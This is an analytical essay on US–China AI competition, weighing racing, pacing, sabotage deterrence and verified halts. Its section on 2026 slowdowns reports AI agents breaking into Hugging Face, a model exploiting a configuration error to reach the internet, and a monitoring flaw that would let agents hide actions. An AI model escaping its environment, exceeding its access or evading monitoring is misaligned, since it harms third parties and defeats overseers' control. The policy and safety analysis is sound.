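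In the second scenario, the government leaves the loopholes open or relaxes the controls. Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China deploys them faster across its economy and armed forces. Huawei and Alibaba data centres spread through poorer countries because they are cheap and good enough. Anthropic expects this close competition to push companies on both sides to release models with less testing, and to make governments reluctant to regulate.

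To reach the first scenario, Anthropic asks the government to close three gaps in the chip controls: smuggling, Chinese use of data centres abroad, and sales of chipmaking equipment. It also wants the government to promote exports of American AI and to punish developers who use the outputs of American models to copy them.

Neither scenario includes an AI escaping human control or the two countries agreeing to slow down, though both possibilities matter to the choice. The comparison gives good reasons to prefer a long lead to a short one, but it doesn't show that a long lead is better than a deal. Anthropic does support safety talks with Chinese experts, and expects them to go best when the United States is far ahead. It also thinks "race" is a misleading word because the competition has no finish line, which is hard to reconcile with Aschenbrenner's view that the first country to reach superintelligence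 could win for good.

### The instruments and their effect on China

American export controls restrict sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. They don't cover remote use, so a Chinese company can legally rent the same chips in another country. According to Anthropic, the *Financial Times* reported that Alibaba and ByteDance train their best models this way in Southeast Asia. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a bill to close this gap, but the Senate had not passed it when Anthropic's paper came out in May.

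Advanced chips can also reach China through smuggling. Federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the American server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers containing such chips to China. Governments can hire more inspectors and increase enforcement budgets, but this doesn't affect chips that have already arrived.

Distillation means training one model on another model's answers. Anthropic alleges that Chinese laboratories open thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models, which gives them much of the benefit of the research at a fraction of the cost. American companies can look for such accounts and share what they find with one another and with the government. Anthropic also wants Congress to make clear that the practice is illegal. Chip controls should also help, since distilling a model well still takes a fair amount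 of compute.

The remaining measure is security. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model. Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that security at American laboratories was so poor that China could easily steal their research secrets, many of which could be explained in an hour's phone call. Anyone who stole the weights of an automated AI researcher could start their own intelligence explosion. None of Anthropic's requests in the 2028 paper covers weight security, though a theft would make the other measures much less effective.

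The controls seem to hold down China's total compute. An analysis that Anthropic cites found that Huawei would produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. Another study estimated that tighter controls would leave the United States with about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. Anthropic sells models that compete with Chinese ones, so its choice of evidence deserves some caution. But Rhodium Group also finds that the chip restrictions keep China's total well below America's, and that leading Chinese developers repeatedly name compute as a main constraint. In 2024, Aschenbrenner thought China had a reasonable chance of making enough chips on older production lines within a few years, but so far it has fallen well short.

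The controls' effect on AI models is much less clear. In May 2026, after years of controls, Anthropic put the American lead at only "at least several months". It blames smuggling, rented chips and distillation for the lead not being larger, and argues for closing those routes. The same facts could also mean that a large shortage of chips does surprisingly little to hold back frontier models. Nobody can observe how good Chinese models would be without the controls, so the evidence doesn't settle which explanation is right.

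Rhodium Group calls the workarounds a partial solution and says tighter American rules could close some of them, but it warns against assuming that anyone can lock in a lead. It expected that within months China would match Mythos, an Anthropic model that can find and exploit software flaws by itself. It found that the controls had encouraged China to compete differently, with cheap open-weight models and wide use of AI in factories and devices. China can also retaliate, because it dominates supplies of magnets, batteries and other materials that American manufacturers need.

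### Whether anyone would control the winner

Tegmark objects that the country that wins the race won't control what it has built. In *The Hopium Wars* he argues that developers are closer to building AI that matches humans at essentially all cognitive tasks than to knowing how to control it. He says most of the work that companies call alignment trains models not to say bad things, rather than not to want bad things. Leading systems also combine a language model with memory, software tools and other components, and research on controlling such combinations has barely begun. He therefore calls the contest a suicide race, in which both sides lose massively if either one builds human-level AI.

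If he is right, a government does no better in an open race than by holding back alone. The trust threshold then falls to zero, so even a small chance that the rival will comply favours a deal.

Amodei replies that loss of control is a real risk but not the default outcome. He thinks the pessimistic argument wrongly assumes that a model pursues one narrow goal with perfect consistency. He takes Anthropic's research to suggest that models learn a wide range of humanlike characters from human writing, and that later training selects among them. He still expects strange and sometimes dangerous behaviour, but thinks developers can reduce it with enough care. Neither man can prove his case, because nobody has built the kind of system they disagree about.

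Another reply is that racing can be the better choice even if the danger is great. Suppose a government is sure to beat its rival if it races. It values a superintelligence under its own control at 100, one under its rival's control at 10 and an AI takeover at 0. It puts the risk of takeover at 70% if it races, so racing is worth 30. If it holds back and its rival carries on alone, it puts the risk at 40%, so that outcome is worth 6. If a deal that both sides keep is worth 80, the government does better by racing unless it thinks the chance that its rival will keep the deal is at least about 32%. But this result depends heavily on how bad the rival's victory would be. If the government valued a superintelligence under its rival's control at 50 instead of 10, holding back alone would also be worth 30, and the deal would be the better choice with any trust at all.

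Tegmark's alternative is to develop "tool AI", which people can control and use for specific tasks, and to forbid anything more powerful until its makers can show in numbers that it is safe. Regulators already expect this of nuclear reactors, whose risk of meltdown must be below 0.0001% a year. He thinks the United States and China would each adopt such rules out of self-interest and then press other countries to follow. That depends on both governments believing in the danger. If China's doesn't, it may keep developing more powerful AI after the United States stops, which is the problem Amodei raises.

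### How racing could backfire

Tegmark also thinks an American race virtually guarantees a Chinese one. *Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly argues that describing AI as a national-security contest helps to create one. Anthropic points out that Beijing began its large chip programmes years before the export controls, so the controls can't have caused them, but a chip programme isn't a race to superintelligence. Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that the Chinese government had not yet grasped what was at stake, and that American advances would make it do so. On his account, American speed would cause part of the Chinese effort that he cites as a reason for that speed.

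Each improvement in American models also gives Chinese developers a better model to copy through distillation, which means training their own models on its outputs. If distillation keeps them a few months behind however fast American laboratories move, then moving faster would give both countries dangerous AI sooner without lengthening the American lead.

Brakel (2024), in *Panda vs. Eagle*, thinks China and Russia would probably attack before they let the United States gain a decisive military advantage. He directs policy at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against AI risks. Anthropic, by contrast, expects an overwhelming American advantage to deter aggression. Both could be right at different times, because an advantage may deter attack once it exists but invite it while one side is still acquiring it. Advocates of racing can't easily answer Brakel by saying that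 superintelligence would not be decisive, because that would also remove much of the reason to race.

A race can also leave safety problems undiscovered. Amodei acknowledges that dangerous behaviour may arise in training without appearing in tests, because models behave differently in different circumstances. Finding it takes time that a company in a close race doesn't want to spend. He and Anthropic argue that a long lead over China relieves this pressure, but it doesn't relieve the pressure from other American companies. Amodei wants a common legal framework to deal with competition inside the democracies, but he said in January 2026 that American policymakers had largely rejected even modest proposals.

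### What the case needs

Racing to win makes sense for a government that thinks AI takeover is unlikely and that victory would last. Racing to gain time for a pause makes sense only if the safety problem is hard enough to need a pause and easy enough to solve during one. If a solution takes decades, as the MIRI team thinks it could, the leader will use up its lead and face the same choice again, with more dangerous AI on both sides.

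The plan to race now and slow down later depends on two conditions. Export controls and the laboratories' security have to be good enough to keep American progress from speeding up China's. Whoever is president when the time comes to slow down must also think the danger justifies giving up part of the lead over China. A president who thinks the danger is a hoax would keep going, and the plan would become a race to win.

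The case for racing also requires that China be unwilling to keep a deal for reasons of its own. If China races mainly because the United States does, American racing is one cause of the distrust used to justify it. Amodei's own assumptions also give reason to doubt his claim that nobody could enforce a deal. He calls chips and chipmaking tools the greatest bottleneck to powerful AI, and thinks that withholding them could hold autocracies back for years. If so, the United States could offer China some of them for keeping an agreement and threaten to withhold them if China broke it. That leverage lasts only while China depends on foreign technology, so an American government that waits for a longer lead before negotiating may have less of it.

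## The case for gaining time without the rival's consent

A government that worries it is developing AI too fast, but doesn't expect its rival to keep a deal, still has two ways to gain time. It can build a lead, then slow down for safety work while staying ahead. Or it can hold the rival back with sabotage or the threat of it. Neither requires China's agreement, but China's response affects how much time either one gains.

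### Greenblatt's plans

The time available for safety work depends partly on how many powerful people take the danger seriously. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) describes five levels of this political will. Greenblatt is a researcher at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on keeping AI systems under control.

| Plan | Who acts | Time for safety work |
|---|---|---|
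| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | About 10 years |
| B | The US government, which secures a national lead | 1 to 3 years |
| C | The leading AI company, which uses its own lead | 2 to 9 months |
| D | A small team inside a company whose leaders give it little support | Almost none |
| E | Almost nobody | None |

Greenblatt estimates the risk of AI takeover at 7% with strong international cooperation and 75% if almost nobody makes an effort, with the other plans in between. These are one researcher's judgements, and the extra time can't explain the whole gap between them. Governments that managed to cooperate for ten years would probably be more careful in other ways too.

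The aim of the shorter plans is to make AI systems trustworthy enough to take over safety research from people, which Greenblatt calls a handoff. A company with a few months to spare would have to do this quickly and perhaps clumsily. A small team without its leaders' backing would have little compute, so it would focus on getting useful safety research from the models it already had. The international plan carries the lowest risk, but Greenblatt weighs how likely each situation is and concludes that most effort should go into helping the leading company and the small team.

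### How much lead there is to spend

Suppose the leader is six months ahead and stops improving its models. A follower that keeps up its old pace catches up in six months. But if the follower has stolen research that saves it two months, and can save another month by copying the leader's released models, it catches up in three. A leader that wants to stay at least a month ahead can then pause for two months. If the follower steals the weights of the leader's best model, the leader has no time to pause.

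If the leader slowed to half speed, it would lose half a month of its lead every month. It could keep this up for four months instead of two, but it would still end up two months behind where full speed would have taken it.

Stopping can also slow the follower. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the AI Futures Project in August 2026, puts the American lead in raw capability at about four to eight months. It estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using American algorithms. If the gap is six months, that means China would progress at half its usual pace. A follower that relies on imitation can therefore stay closer to a moving leader, but takes longer to close the remaining gap once the leader stops.

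Other estimates of the lead measure different things. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei wrote in November that the leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. The 6 to 12 months is the upper end of the usual gap, not an estimate of today's gap. The "substantial lead in compute" that Anthropic describes is in computing power, not model quality.

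Comparing released models can also understate the lead, because a company may withhold its best model for months. The AI Futures Project wants the United States to slow down and Anthropic wants tighter chip controls, so neither is neutral. Still, by both groups' figures, the lead is closer to months than years. If they are right, the United States acting alone could reach only the bottom of Greenblatt's range of one to three years, and only if it kept its research from being stolen.

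### One-sided slowdowns in 2026

Anthropic once pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties its precautions to what its models can do, and said it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Under this rule, only the leader would ever pause, and only until a competitor got close. If every company adopted it, two companies that were tied would both keep going, however dangerous they thought their models were.

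Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June, and Amodei later wrote that the company had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post critical of the company, quotes the remark.

OpenAI's pauses came after accidents. Its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, and Altman said this forced OpenAI to pause training. Axios also quoted him saying the industry might have to slow down to give society time "to harden around some of these new capability levels". Heath reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) that the company paused frontier training efforts in August and moved resources to safety.

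In September another OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The company stopped training its most capable models and had teams of agents try to break out of their test environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed. It resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after stopping, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

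Eleven days was long enough to repair software but not to establish whether the safeguards worked. METR and Redwood Research later reported weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not checked the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

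In his September essay, Amodei argued for slowing down before an accident forces a slowdown. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the entire internet by infecting its computers. He proposed giving outside evaluators much the same access as staff, as bank supervisors sometimes have, so that they could confirm that safety work was keeping up. The essay did not itself delay any AI development, and Anthropic's only firm commitment in it was to let the evaluators in.

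Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) says that stopping or pausing AI altogether is "both infeasible and undesirable", but that the industry should slow down during the most dangerous period. Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, from November to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reported that no incident had prompted the delay, that Anthropic might extend it, and that the company had used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reported that Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving over 100 more, though smaller-scale research continued.

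Amodei called six weeks "very substantial". A delay of that length would use up a much larger share of a company's lead than of the country's. It is nearly half of a three-month lead over another American company, but only about an eighth to a quarter of a lead of 6 to 12 months over China.

Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Safety research is exempt. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days and to let a government agency extend it. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days absurdly short. He supposes that six more generations of models will follow once AI starts building its own successors. Even if every wait caused a full delay, six waits of 14 days would add only 84 days.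 Waits of 60 to 90 days would add about 12 to 18 months, which is more than most estimates of the American lead. The voluntary rule would therefore gain little time and pose little risk to that lead. The legal rule might erase the lead unless China also followed it or slowed down for lack of American models to copy.

#### Whether rivals followed

Rival companies were more willing to copy the promises than the delays. Altman said that OpenAI, too, would admit embedded evaluators. Musk thought that research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding a model gives rivals less to copy, but its developer can still use it to build the next one.

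Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, during OpenAI's 11-day pause. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker, while Anthropic was delaying its own training run. A release shows only that a company had finished a model, so Google might have slowed its later training without announcing it, but there is no public sign that it did.

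On the day Amodei published his second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how intelligent superintelligence may become and shared safety standards for increasingly powerful models. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have both acknowledged the competitive disadvantages of slowing down. In October, Altman had taken his staff through three industry proposals for pacing AI development. *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem*, in The Information, predicted that he would struggle to get every leading developer to agree on one.

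A rival that might follow also needs to know that the slowdown is real. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. But the delay had already appeared in the company's October share prospectus, where false statements carry legal risk, so the blog accepts that Anthropic moved something. Anthropic also kept selling its products and released new versions of two models ten days before its shares began trading.

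### What the government could require

A law that bound every American company would leave only the foreign rival to worry about. The AI Futures Project's August proposals describe four ways to write such a law.

The simplest way to gain time is a temporary pause, which the government could enforce by making companies use all their compute to serve outside customers. A rule meant to last longer would reserve at least 70% of compute for customers and 25% for safety research, leaving about 5% for making models more capable. Since safety research and capability research are hard to tell apart, companies would have to publish most of the code and results from the safety share. A company that used that share to improve its models would then be paying for work that benefited its competitors.

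Another option is to bar companies from using a model in their research until nine months after it finishes training. This would have the most effect if AI were greatly speeding up AI research, and little if it weren't, so people who doubt such a speedup have less reason to object. It would also delay when a misaligned model could sabotage research or train its successor to share its aims.

The AI Futures Project prefers a rule that limits risk directly. Independent assessors with access to each company would estimate its chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and the government would set a maximum, perhaps 1% a month. In the project's example, going at full speed carries a 75% risk of irreversible AI takeover, and pacing while staying ahead of China lowers that to about 40%. If three companies each ran an independent 1% risk every month, their combined risk would reach 40% after 17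 months. If the dangerous period lasted 30 months, each would have to stay just under 0.6% a month to keep the combined risk at 40%. Nobody can currently measure such risks that finely. The project accepts that companies would pressure the assessors and that a malicious government could use the assessors' judgements against companies it disliked.

The obvious objection is that China would win. The project replies that China might choose to regulate as well, and that the United States could speed up again if China got close. Speeding up again would work only if American officials noticed in time and acted at once. To notice in time, they would need good estimates of how capable unreleased Chinese models were.

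Slowing down might even leave the United States further ahead when superhuman AI arrives. Suppose it has a six-month lead, but its security is so poor that China would steal the first superhuman model soon after an American company built it. Racing would leave it almost no lead. If it instead used three months of its lead to secure its laboratories, and the new security held, it would still have a three-month lead when it built the model. The project thinks this is possible because American companies are far from able to keep out a determined foreign government.

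The project is confident that aggressive pacing should start by the time companies would rather fire all their software engineers than give up AI. Its members' median forecasts for that point ranged from 2027 to 2030, and they disagreed about whether to start immediately. In November the AI Futures Project released a new forecast, titled to the effect that an intelligence explosion in 2027 looked likely after all. Starting early uses up time while the models are weaker and less useful for safety research. But a government that waits may change its mind, or still be debating whether AI has reached the threshold when AI is already well past it.

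The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, is more doubtful about slowing down at all. It finds evidence of rapid progress towards automating AI research, but says it is less clear how much this would speed up AI or how dangerous it would be. It calls "pacing" a vague term that could cover many policies, and warns against taking a decision to slow progress lightly. It does support preparing, partly because a public backlash could otherwise produce badly reasoned measures such as broad bans on data centres. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the American advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions.

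A lead of this size certainly leaves enough time for some precautions, but not for a long safety programme. The AI Futures Project expects domestic pacing to gain at most a year or so, while an international agreement might gain years or even decades. In its recommended scenario, *AI 2040*, the American and Chinese governments both have to act to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

### Threatening to disable the rival's project

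A government whose lead is too small to let it slow down safely might try to stop its rival from advancing. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe a form of deterrence that they call mutual assured AI malfunction. If a state tries to dominate the world through AI, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds, and the threat of sabotage discourages every state from trying. Deterrence is one of the strategy's three parts. The others are nonproliferation, which includes keeping advanced chips out of the wrong hands, and competitiveness.

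The name recalls mutual assured destruction, under which nuclear states avoid attacking because the victim could destroy them in return. A nuclear state can retaliate after it is attacked, but a state that fears a rival's superintelligence has to strike before the project is finished, because afterwards it may be unable to. Hendrycks and his co-authors think the threatened state would have good reason to strike, since its rival could use a superintelligence to dominate it, and a superintelligence that escaped control could destroy everyone.

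They describe an escalation ladder, a sequence of increasingly severe actions. A state would first spy on its rival, then secretly degrade the rival's training runs. If that failed, it could openly use cyberattacks to disable a data centre's cooling or a nearby power plant. The next steps are physical attacks on data centres and, in the worst case, wider hostilities. They argue that the great powers are already roughly in this position, whether or not those powers have said so.

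The threat of sabotage works worst against the government most likely to race, as an invented example shows. A confident government might value finishing its project at 100, holding back at 60, and having the project sabotaged at 40. It holds back only if it thinks the chance of sabotage stopping the project is above 67%. A government that fears losing control of its own AI might value finishing at only 75. If its other values are the same, it holds back once it thinks the chance is above 43%. To stop the project, the rival has to notice it in time, decide to attack and succeed. If each of those is 80% likely given the one before, the chance of all three is 51%, which is enough to deter the fearful government but not the confident one.

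#### Seeing the project

A rival can easily find a large data centre but can't easily tell what work is being done inside it. The same chips can answer customers' questions or run thousands of AI systems doing research, and a breakthrough in algorithms may not change anything visible from outside. The proposal by Hendrycks and his co-authors therefore relies largely on espionage. Laboratories employ many people and were poorly defended against foreign intelligence services in 2025, so a rival might learn a great deal from stolen files or from insiders.

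That conflicts with spending a lead, which requires laboratories to stop their research from being stolen. Anthropic used its delay for security work that, if successful, would make its progress harder for China to follow. A rival that could no longer follow the project might assume the worst and act on that assumption. Governments could deliberately reveal some facts while protecting weights and algorithms, but that requires cooperation, and this strategy was meant to work without much of it.

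#### Making the threat credible

The threatened government has to believe that an attack would work, and that its rival would accept the consequences. An attack that causes only a short delay may not be much of a punishment, and developers can shorten the delay by keeping copies of a model in several places and restarting an interrupted training run. The Stuxnet computer worm is thought to have destroyed about a thousand centrifuges at an Iranian enrichment plant before researchers discovered it in 2010, but Iran repaired the damage and went on enriching uranium.

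Hendrycks and his co-authors think the attacker has the advantage, because AI projects depend on large, exposed facilities that would be difficult to defend, and a rival could attack more than once. This seems plausible for projects that need huge data centres, but less so if developers learn to spread training across many small sites or come to need less compute.

China might also be unwilling to attack an American data centre openly, because the United States has nuclear weapons. A Chinese leader who wasn't sure that the American project was dangerous might prefer to wait, and an American president who expected China to wait would not be deterred. The same doubt applies to an American threat against China.

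#### Agreeing on the red line

Each side must also know what would provoke an attack. Nuclear deterrence is meant to prevent an unmistakable event, the use of a nuclear weapon, but AI becomes more capable gradually. The share of Anthropic's AI research that Claude leads, for example, has no obvious danger point. An observer in Beijing would struggle to decide what percentage justified sabotage, and would find it even harder to know when Anthropic had reached it. A government could keep taking small steps, none of them worth a war, until it was too late for its rival to act.

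Supporters of the strategy can reply that deterrence has often worked with vague limits, and that uncertainty may make states more cautious. A vague limit does encourage caution in a government that fears going too far, but it may lead a government to attack early if it thinks its rival is about to cross the line secretly. One candidate for a clearer line is handing AI research over to AI with no meaningful human involvement, which Hendrycks and his co-authors single out as especially dangerous. They also want states to explain their escalation ladders to one another.

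#### Keeping sabotage from becoming war

A cyberattack on a power plant might cut power to hospitals as well as a data centre, and the country attacked might think a war had begun. Hendrycks and his co-authors propose building data centres away from cities, so that an attack would harm fewer people. The White House announced an AI incident hotline with China in September, which might let one side explain an accident before the other blamed it on sabotage, but it couldn't reassure a government that really had been sabotaged.

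The MIRI team thinks mutual threats carry a high risk of war. Hendrycks and his co-authors can answer that an unrestrained race already gives states a reason to attack, and that making the threat explicit at least lets them prepare limited responses. That is a fair reply when the alternative is a race, but it doesn't show that threats are safer than a verified agreement, which might give each side the same information without requiring anyone to be ready to bomb a data centre.

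A government could also sabotage its rival simply to lengthen its own lead, but that undermines deterrence. The rival has a reason to hold back if it expects to be left alone when it stays below the red line. If it is attacked anyway, it gains nothing by holding back and has more reason to hide its work or retaliate. The attacker also gains time for safety work only if it slows down. If it keeps racing, sabotage improves its chance of winning without making it more likely to control the AI it builds.

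### A lead as bargaining power

A lead might be worth having even if a government can't use much of it. Aschenbrenner and Amodei both hope that a rival will have more reason to accept a deal if it expects to lose an open race.

An American lead can reduce the trust China needs to prefer a deal to a race. In the earlier example of a close race, with a 20% chance of catastrophe, racing is worth 44 to China if it has an even chance of winning. If American progress cuts China's chance of winning to 20%, racing is worth about 22. A deal is worth 60 to China if both sides keep it and 10 if only the United States breaks it, so the trust China needs falls from 68% to 25%.

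But China's trust may fall too. If it starts at 50%, China refuses when the race is level. If it falls to 30% while the United States builds its lead, China accepts, but if it falls to 20%, China still refuses despite its weaker position. The outcome depends on whether the methods used to get ahead reduce China's trust by more than the lead reduces the trust China needs to accept.

The terms also matter, because an agreement that froze the American advantage might be worth only 20 to China, slightly less than racing from behind. In that case, no amount of trust would persuade China to agree. To use its leverage, the United States would have to offer China something valuable while it was ahead, when American voters might see the least reason to do so.

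Critics think the usual way of building a lead makes an agreement less likely. The Decoder called a June essay by Amodei "Cold War logic in AI clothing" because it treats cooperation mainly as an alliance of democracies that excludes autocracies. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* criticises the belief, common among American policymakers, that whoever reaches human-level AI first wins. If the Chinese government thinks Washington believes this, it has little reason to expect a powerful America to keep its promises. It may see even a sincere safety proposal as an attempt to make the American lead permanent, as the *Global Times* did with Amodei's.

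The AI Futures Project suggests a less threatening way to bargain. The United States would start with the level of risk it could reach by slowing down alone. It would slow down further if China adopted similar rules, and relax its own limits if China sped up. Unlike chip restrictions, this approach requires the leader to give something up from the beginning, so it is better evidence that the leader really fears the danger. It could also start small, like Anthropic's six-week delay. But China would have to be able to see that American laboratories had slowed down, and so far even Americans outside those laboratories have had to rely on what the companies say.

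## The case for a verified deal: a slow climb or a full halt

China has little reason to join a slowdown it can't check. Two detailed proposals try to address this problem by assuming that each side will cheat if it can. *AI 2040: Plan A*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, describes a slow climb in which the United States and China raise the limits on AI together and reach superintelligence in 2040 instead of 2030. MIRI's technical governance team drafted a treaty in November 2025 that would stop general AI from becoming more capable, possibly for decades.

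### The slow climb, step by step

*AI 2040* is a year-by-year story that the AI Futures Project describes as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the story, the American government makes good decisions throughout. Every other government acts as the Project thinks it really would, including by trying to thwart the United States when doing so would benefit it.

In the scenario, AI dominates the 2028 presidential election, and the winner has five options: A (a verified slowdown), B (holding China back, by sabotage if necessary), C (using up the lead), D (racing) and S (a halt, from "shut it all down"). The first four letters correspond roughly to those in a scheme by Greenblatt, a co-author of the scenario. The president chooses the verified slowdown.

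The blogger Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, explains the deal in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The deal begins with joint control of new chips. The few firms that design and make advanced chips are all in the United States, China or countries that depend on one of the two. Both governments would tell these firms to supply only licensed customers and would send inspectors to check that they comply.

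The two governments would then look for the chips already in use. Most are in data centres too large to hide, and the manufacturers' customer records would help trace the rest. The paper predicts that the governments would find nearly all of them.

Next, the owners would have to move their chips into data centres that the other country can inspect. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, told Lawfare in August that there would be two kinds. One kind would serve customers, whose conversations would stay as private as they are now. The connections between its chips would be slow enough to make training a model there extremely inefficient. Companies would do all research and training in the other kind, monitored by inspectors from the United States, China and perhaps neutral countries such as Singapore and Switzerland.

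With the chips under inspection, the two governments would set a ceiling on how capable an AI anyone may train. The deal would open with a temporary stop, and from the early 2030s both countries would raise the ceiling together, by the same amount. Existing companies, such as Anthropic and Alibaba, would still do the training, and people anywhere in the world could use the results. Each country would regulate its own companies, with no world regulator.

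Companies would also have to publish what happens in the research data centres, including how they train each model. Kokotajlo thinks this is the foundation of the deal. Anyone could see whether a company was breaking the rules, so the deal would depend much less on a small regulator that might lack expertise or come under the industry's influence. Outside scientists could study what causes misalignment. A company would find it harder to train a chatbot that secretly promotes its owner's favourite candidate. Publication would also let other companies and countries catch up, which Kokotajlo wants because he fears that one company or government will control all the most powerful AI.

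In the mid-2030s the two governments stop raising the limit on AI capability, at about the level of the best human experts. Huge numbers of these AIs then work on alignment inside guarded data centres. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising an interview with Kokotajlo for the 80,000 Hours podcast, say the pause can go on indefinitely if the AIs can't solve it. In the story they succeed by about 2040. Governments then trust the AIs enough to give them the final say over a few dangerous powers, such as launching nuclear weapons, while human leaders still make everyday policy. The AIs build superintelligence only after that. Alexander says that if the AIs ask to wait until 2100 to be sure, people should let them.

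The plan also prepares for the deal to collapse. By then, the world would have far more chips than when the deal began, and this compute overhang would make a resumed race faster. Tom Davidson objects in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* that the plan itself creates the overhang. To limit the danger, each new data centre would have a kill switch that either government could use. In case somebody tampered with the switches, the United States could build its data centres in Mongolia and China could build its own in Canada. Each government could then easily seize the other's data centres, and the owners would probably destroy the chips first. Hendrycks and his co-authors also rely on each side's ability to destroy the other's projects, but under this plan the two governments would agree beforehand on what to destroy and how, which might make the destruction less likely to start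 a war.

### What each side gets and gives up

The authors think China would accept because it has much the same fears as the United States and is also losing the race. Its leaders would see AI moving too fast, disrupting society and posing a danger they couldn't rule out. They would prefer an enforced tie to a race they expected to lose. China would also get to read American research. In return, it would have to open its data centres to American inspectors, share control of its chip factories and give up any hope of winning outright.

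The United States would give up more than China, because it would lose its lead, its laboratories' secrets and the freedom to decide alone how fast to go. In return, it would get the right to see what China was building and protection from a race that it might win and then lose control of the AI it had built.

Kokotajlo pictures continuous cooperation rather than a one-time treaty. He compares the plan to the alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union in the Second World War, with hundreds of officials on each side in constant contact. The Soviet Union was spying on the American atomic bomb project at the time, so the allies cooperated closely without much trust. But they had an enemy that was already attacking them, and a misaligned superintelligence doesn't exist yet.

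His one regret about the story is that nothing important happens in it until the deal with China. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same, since a working American system would make the offer more believable.

The authors expect something worse than what they recommend. They give their plan, or something like it, a 5 to 20% chance of happening, according to Rodriguez and Cox. Lawfare's interviewer said Kokotajlo had raised his own estimate from 15% to 18% after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and had cut his estimate for an all-out race from 30% to 20%.

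### The draft halt

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by the United States and China. The two countries would be the first members of its governing council, and the coalition would recruit as many others as possible. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but nobody else did, a third party would probably reach the frontier within a couple of years.

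The draft limits training by the number of arithmetic operations a training run uses.

| Operations in the training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |

The upper limit is low enough that nobody could train another general model on the scale of DeepSeek's R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, or OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10²⁴. People could keep using existing models, including these two, which anyone can already download.

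To enforce the limits, intelligence agencies and police would track down existing chips using sales records, electricity use, inspections and whistleblowers. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory. Nobody could keep more than 16 Nvidia H100s, or the equivalent, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s together cost about $500,000 in 2025 and, at half their top speed, would take around two years to reach the upper limit.

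The coalition would also ban research that makes general AI more capable or makes cheating harder to detect. Scher and colleagues admit that banning research is normally a bad idea, but argue that limits on training alone would soon stop working. They cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of capability to a third every year. At that rate, in just over four years a training run below 10²² operations, which needs no approval, could produce what takes 10²⁴ today. A single discovery can also bring years of progress at once. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven.

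Only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, so Scher and colleagues think governments could monitor it through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. Developers of medium-sized models would be allowed to use only approved methods, because any unfamiliar method would be a sign of banned research. The coalition would exempt narrow uses such as self-driving cars.

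Inspections can expose a secret violation but can't stop a country from breaking the rules openly. If a country did that, or refused to join, the coalition would use export controls, diplomacy and sanctions, and then any other means its members had to disrupt that country's AI project. The halt therefore needs the consent of the great powers but not of everyone else. Stopping a determined outsider could require the same sabotage that Hendrycks and his co-authors describe.

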